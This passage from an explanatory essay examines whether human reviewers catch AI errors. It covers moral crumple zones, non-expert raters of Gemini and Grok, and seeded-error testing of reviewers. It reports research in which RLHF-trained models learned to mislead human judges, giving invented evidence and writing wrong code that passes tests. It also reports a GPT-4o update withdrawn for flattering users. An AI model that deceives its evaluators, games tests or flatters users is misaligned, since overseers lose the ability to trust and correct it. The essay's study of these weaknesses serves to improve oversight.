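If the office would have dropped a bad system without the rule, the rule does harm by legitimising the system and keeping it in use. But if the office would have let the software decide alone, even a caseworker who catches 30% of the errors spares some claimants a false accusation. A caseworker can also hear appeals, which takes less skill than spotting an error unprompted because the claimant explains what went wrong.

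Green wants government agencies to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. He doesn't conclude that they should leave decisions to algorithms. His standard is sensible for private employers too, but few of the organisations discussed here could currently meet it.

### Who takes the blame for a missed error?

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failures. They look responsible because they were there, even though they had limited control over what happened. Blaming them protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

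One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed the accident on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe that clogged and started the accident.

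Another example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Media coverage soon focused on the safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Within months she faced possible criminal charges.

A generalist reviewer could easily end up in the same position. Suppose a monolingual post-editor approves a leaflet in which the AI has mistranslated a dose. The wrong dose is plausible and the sentence reads well, so the editor has no way to see the mistake. If a patient is harmed, the company's records will show that a person approved the leaflet.

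Naming the reviewer can help or hurt, depending on how much control they had over the decision. Under SB 1120, a written denial to a patient's doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible. This is useful if that clinician really made the decision, because the doctor can call to contest it. But if the insurer expects clinicians to work too fast to read the files, the doctor will be angry at someone who didn't set the pace.

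Elish accepts that the nearest person doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and its manufacturer took the blame. The technicians couldn't see that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had months to find the software error before the story became public. The dispute over Cigna's denials has also focused on the company rather than individual doctors. Operators can also be partly at fault. The Uber driver was looking down shortly before the crash, though it was unclear whether she was looking at her phone or the screen she was supposed to monitor.

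Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, and not about legal liability. She observes that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, and that no certificate covers how well the pilot and the autopilot handle that moment together. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act have a similar gap. The provider must design a system that people can oversee, and the deployer must supply competent people, but neither article explicitly requires anyone to test how many errors the people and the system catch together.

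### Non-experts who rate AI answers

AI developers also pay human reviewers to rate their models' answers, then use the ratings to measure progress or train the models. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second model to predict which answers people will rate highly, then adjusts the original model to produce answers that score well on that prediction. If raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, RLHF rewards both.

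In December 2024, Google reportedly told contractors who rated Gemini's answers to stop skipping questions outside their expertise. The contractors worked through GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company, and their old guidelines told them to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new guidelines read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge," according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which drew on a TechCrunch report. Contractors now had to rate the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the field.

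Google replied that raters also judge style and format. This is reasonable, since someone with no medical training can tell whether an answer about heart medicine is easy to follow. The company added that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help it measure how well its systems work. Even so, if Google averages the ratings without considering the notes, a clear but wrong answer can raise a model's score, and the company may choose the worse of two models even if it never trains on the ratings.

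Google repeated in 2025 that the ratings don't directly affect its models, as Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports. The ratings could still affect the models indirectly. Internal documents seen by Wired suggest that GlobalLogic was using human raters to train an automatic rater, according to a passage quoted on Slashdot.

The raters' working conditions don't favour careful checking either. One "generalist rater" for Google told the Guardian they had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes (report reproduced in casilli.fr, *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, 2025). Generalist raters started at $16 an hour, while "super raters", who usually had a master's degree or a doctorate, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work (The Nation, 2025). Many super raters were writers or teachers, and their degrees don't make them domain experts on every question.

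In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI laid off at least 500 of the people who prepared training data for its chatbot, Grok, cutting its team of general "AI tutors" while hiring specialist ones (Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*). The data team had about 1,500 people before the cuts. The company had just asked the team to take tests in areas such as coding, finance and medicine, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*.

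The change suggests that xAI valued specialists' ratings more, but the company doesn't seem to have published a comparison and may also have wanted to save money. It may have changed course since, because Miller (2026), in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*, reports that it had paused specialist hiring for the team by early June 2026.

### Training that makes errors harder to catch

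Poor ratings can let errors through, and they can also teach a model to make errors that people find harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF.

In one task, 35 people recruited online had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They saw the model's choice and its argument for it. In the other, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests.

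The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their answers more often afterward. The table shows the detection rates, calculated from the share of wrong answers that people accepted. The rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and they count an unsure verdict as a detected error.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Errors caught before training | Errors caught after training |
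|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Answers that a model of human judges on this task would accept | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading | Answers that chatbot users in general would prefer | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

After training, the reading model gave more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence for its wrong answers. The programming model wrote wrong programs that were harder to read and passed all the tests the students thought of. The students spent slightly longer on these programs rather than relaxing.

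The set-up made people easy to mislead. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Most people need about 15 minutes to read that much, but the participants had only three, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Wen and colleagues also deliberately made the programming reward crude, though they based it on how the students tested programs. The models were small and dated from 2023, and current models would get many more of these questions right.

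The study didn't compare experts with non-experts, so it can't show how much specialist raters would help. But in one version, the training rewarded only correct answers. That model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often. This is a good reason to spend money on accurate ratings, whether from experts with enough time or from automated tests.

A milder problem later appeared in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

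An employer's detection rate for AI errors can go out of date. If a supplier trains a new version of its AI on what reviewers tend to approve, the reviewers may catch a smaller share of its errors even though they work as before.

### Testing the claim with seeded errors

An organisation that wants to claim its reviewers catch errors can test them by planting errors in their normal work. The reviewers know tests take place but not which items are tests. A planted error counts as caught only if the reviewer corrects it or stops the item because of it. The organisation must make sure no planted error reaches a customer, even if the reviewer misses it.

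A perfect score doesn't prove that reviewers catch everything. If they miss a share *p* of such errors, the chance that they catch all *n* seeded errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give a perfect score only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The table compares this shortcut with the exact result.

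| Seeded errors, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate (3 ÷ *n*) | Exact figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

Reviewers who catch all 60 errors could therefore still be missing up to about 5% of errors overall. If 5% of the AI's outputs contain an error, reviewers could miss up to 2.5 errors per 1,000 outputs. If they miss three of the 60, the observed miss rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12%.

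The result applies to the reviewers as a group. If six reviewers each caught all ten seeded errors they were given, any one of them could still miss about a quarter of such errors in the long run.

Most employers can learn something useful with less precision than this. If a generalist catches 18 of 60 errors, their true detection rate is probably between 20% and 43%, which is enough to distinguish them from an expert who catches 80%.

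The test also has to include correct outputs, so that the organisation can report the false alarm rate alongside the detection rate.

The hardest part of testing a reviewer with planted errors is making them resemble real ones. Suppose 40% of an AI's real errors are visible slips, such as misspelled names, and the other 60% are omissions and fluent mistranslations. A generalist catches 95% of the slips and 20% of the rest, or 50% overall. If the tester plants only misspelled names, the generalist will score about 95%.

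Seeded errors are best modeled on mistakes that an expert audit has found in the current AI's output, though the expert may have missed some. Seeded omissions need particular care, since deleting a sentence can leave an obvious gap that a real omission wouldn't.

Seeded errors should also be rare. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time and the tester hides 60 errors among 300 outputs, about one output in five will contain an error, and the reviewers will probably become more alert than usual. Spreading the same 60 errors over 6,000 outputs raises the error rate only to about 2%. The test takes longer, but its result will be closer to the reviewers' normal performance.

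A company that has done all this can make a much stronger claim than "a human reviews every output". It could tell customers that its reviewers caught all 60 errors planted in their normal work over the past three months, and that it estimates they miss at most 5% of such errors.

A company with a poor result, or none, can still be honest by describing the check more narrowly. For example, a publisher whose proofreaders can't read English could tell readers that software translated the novel and that an editor corrected the French.
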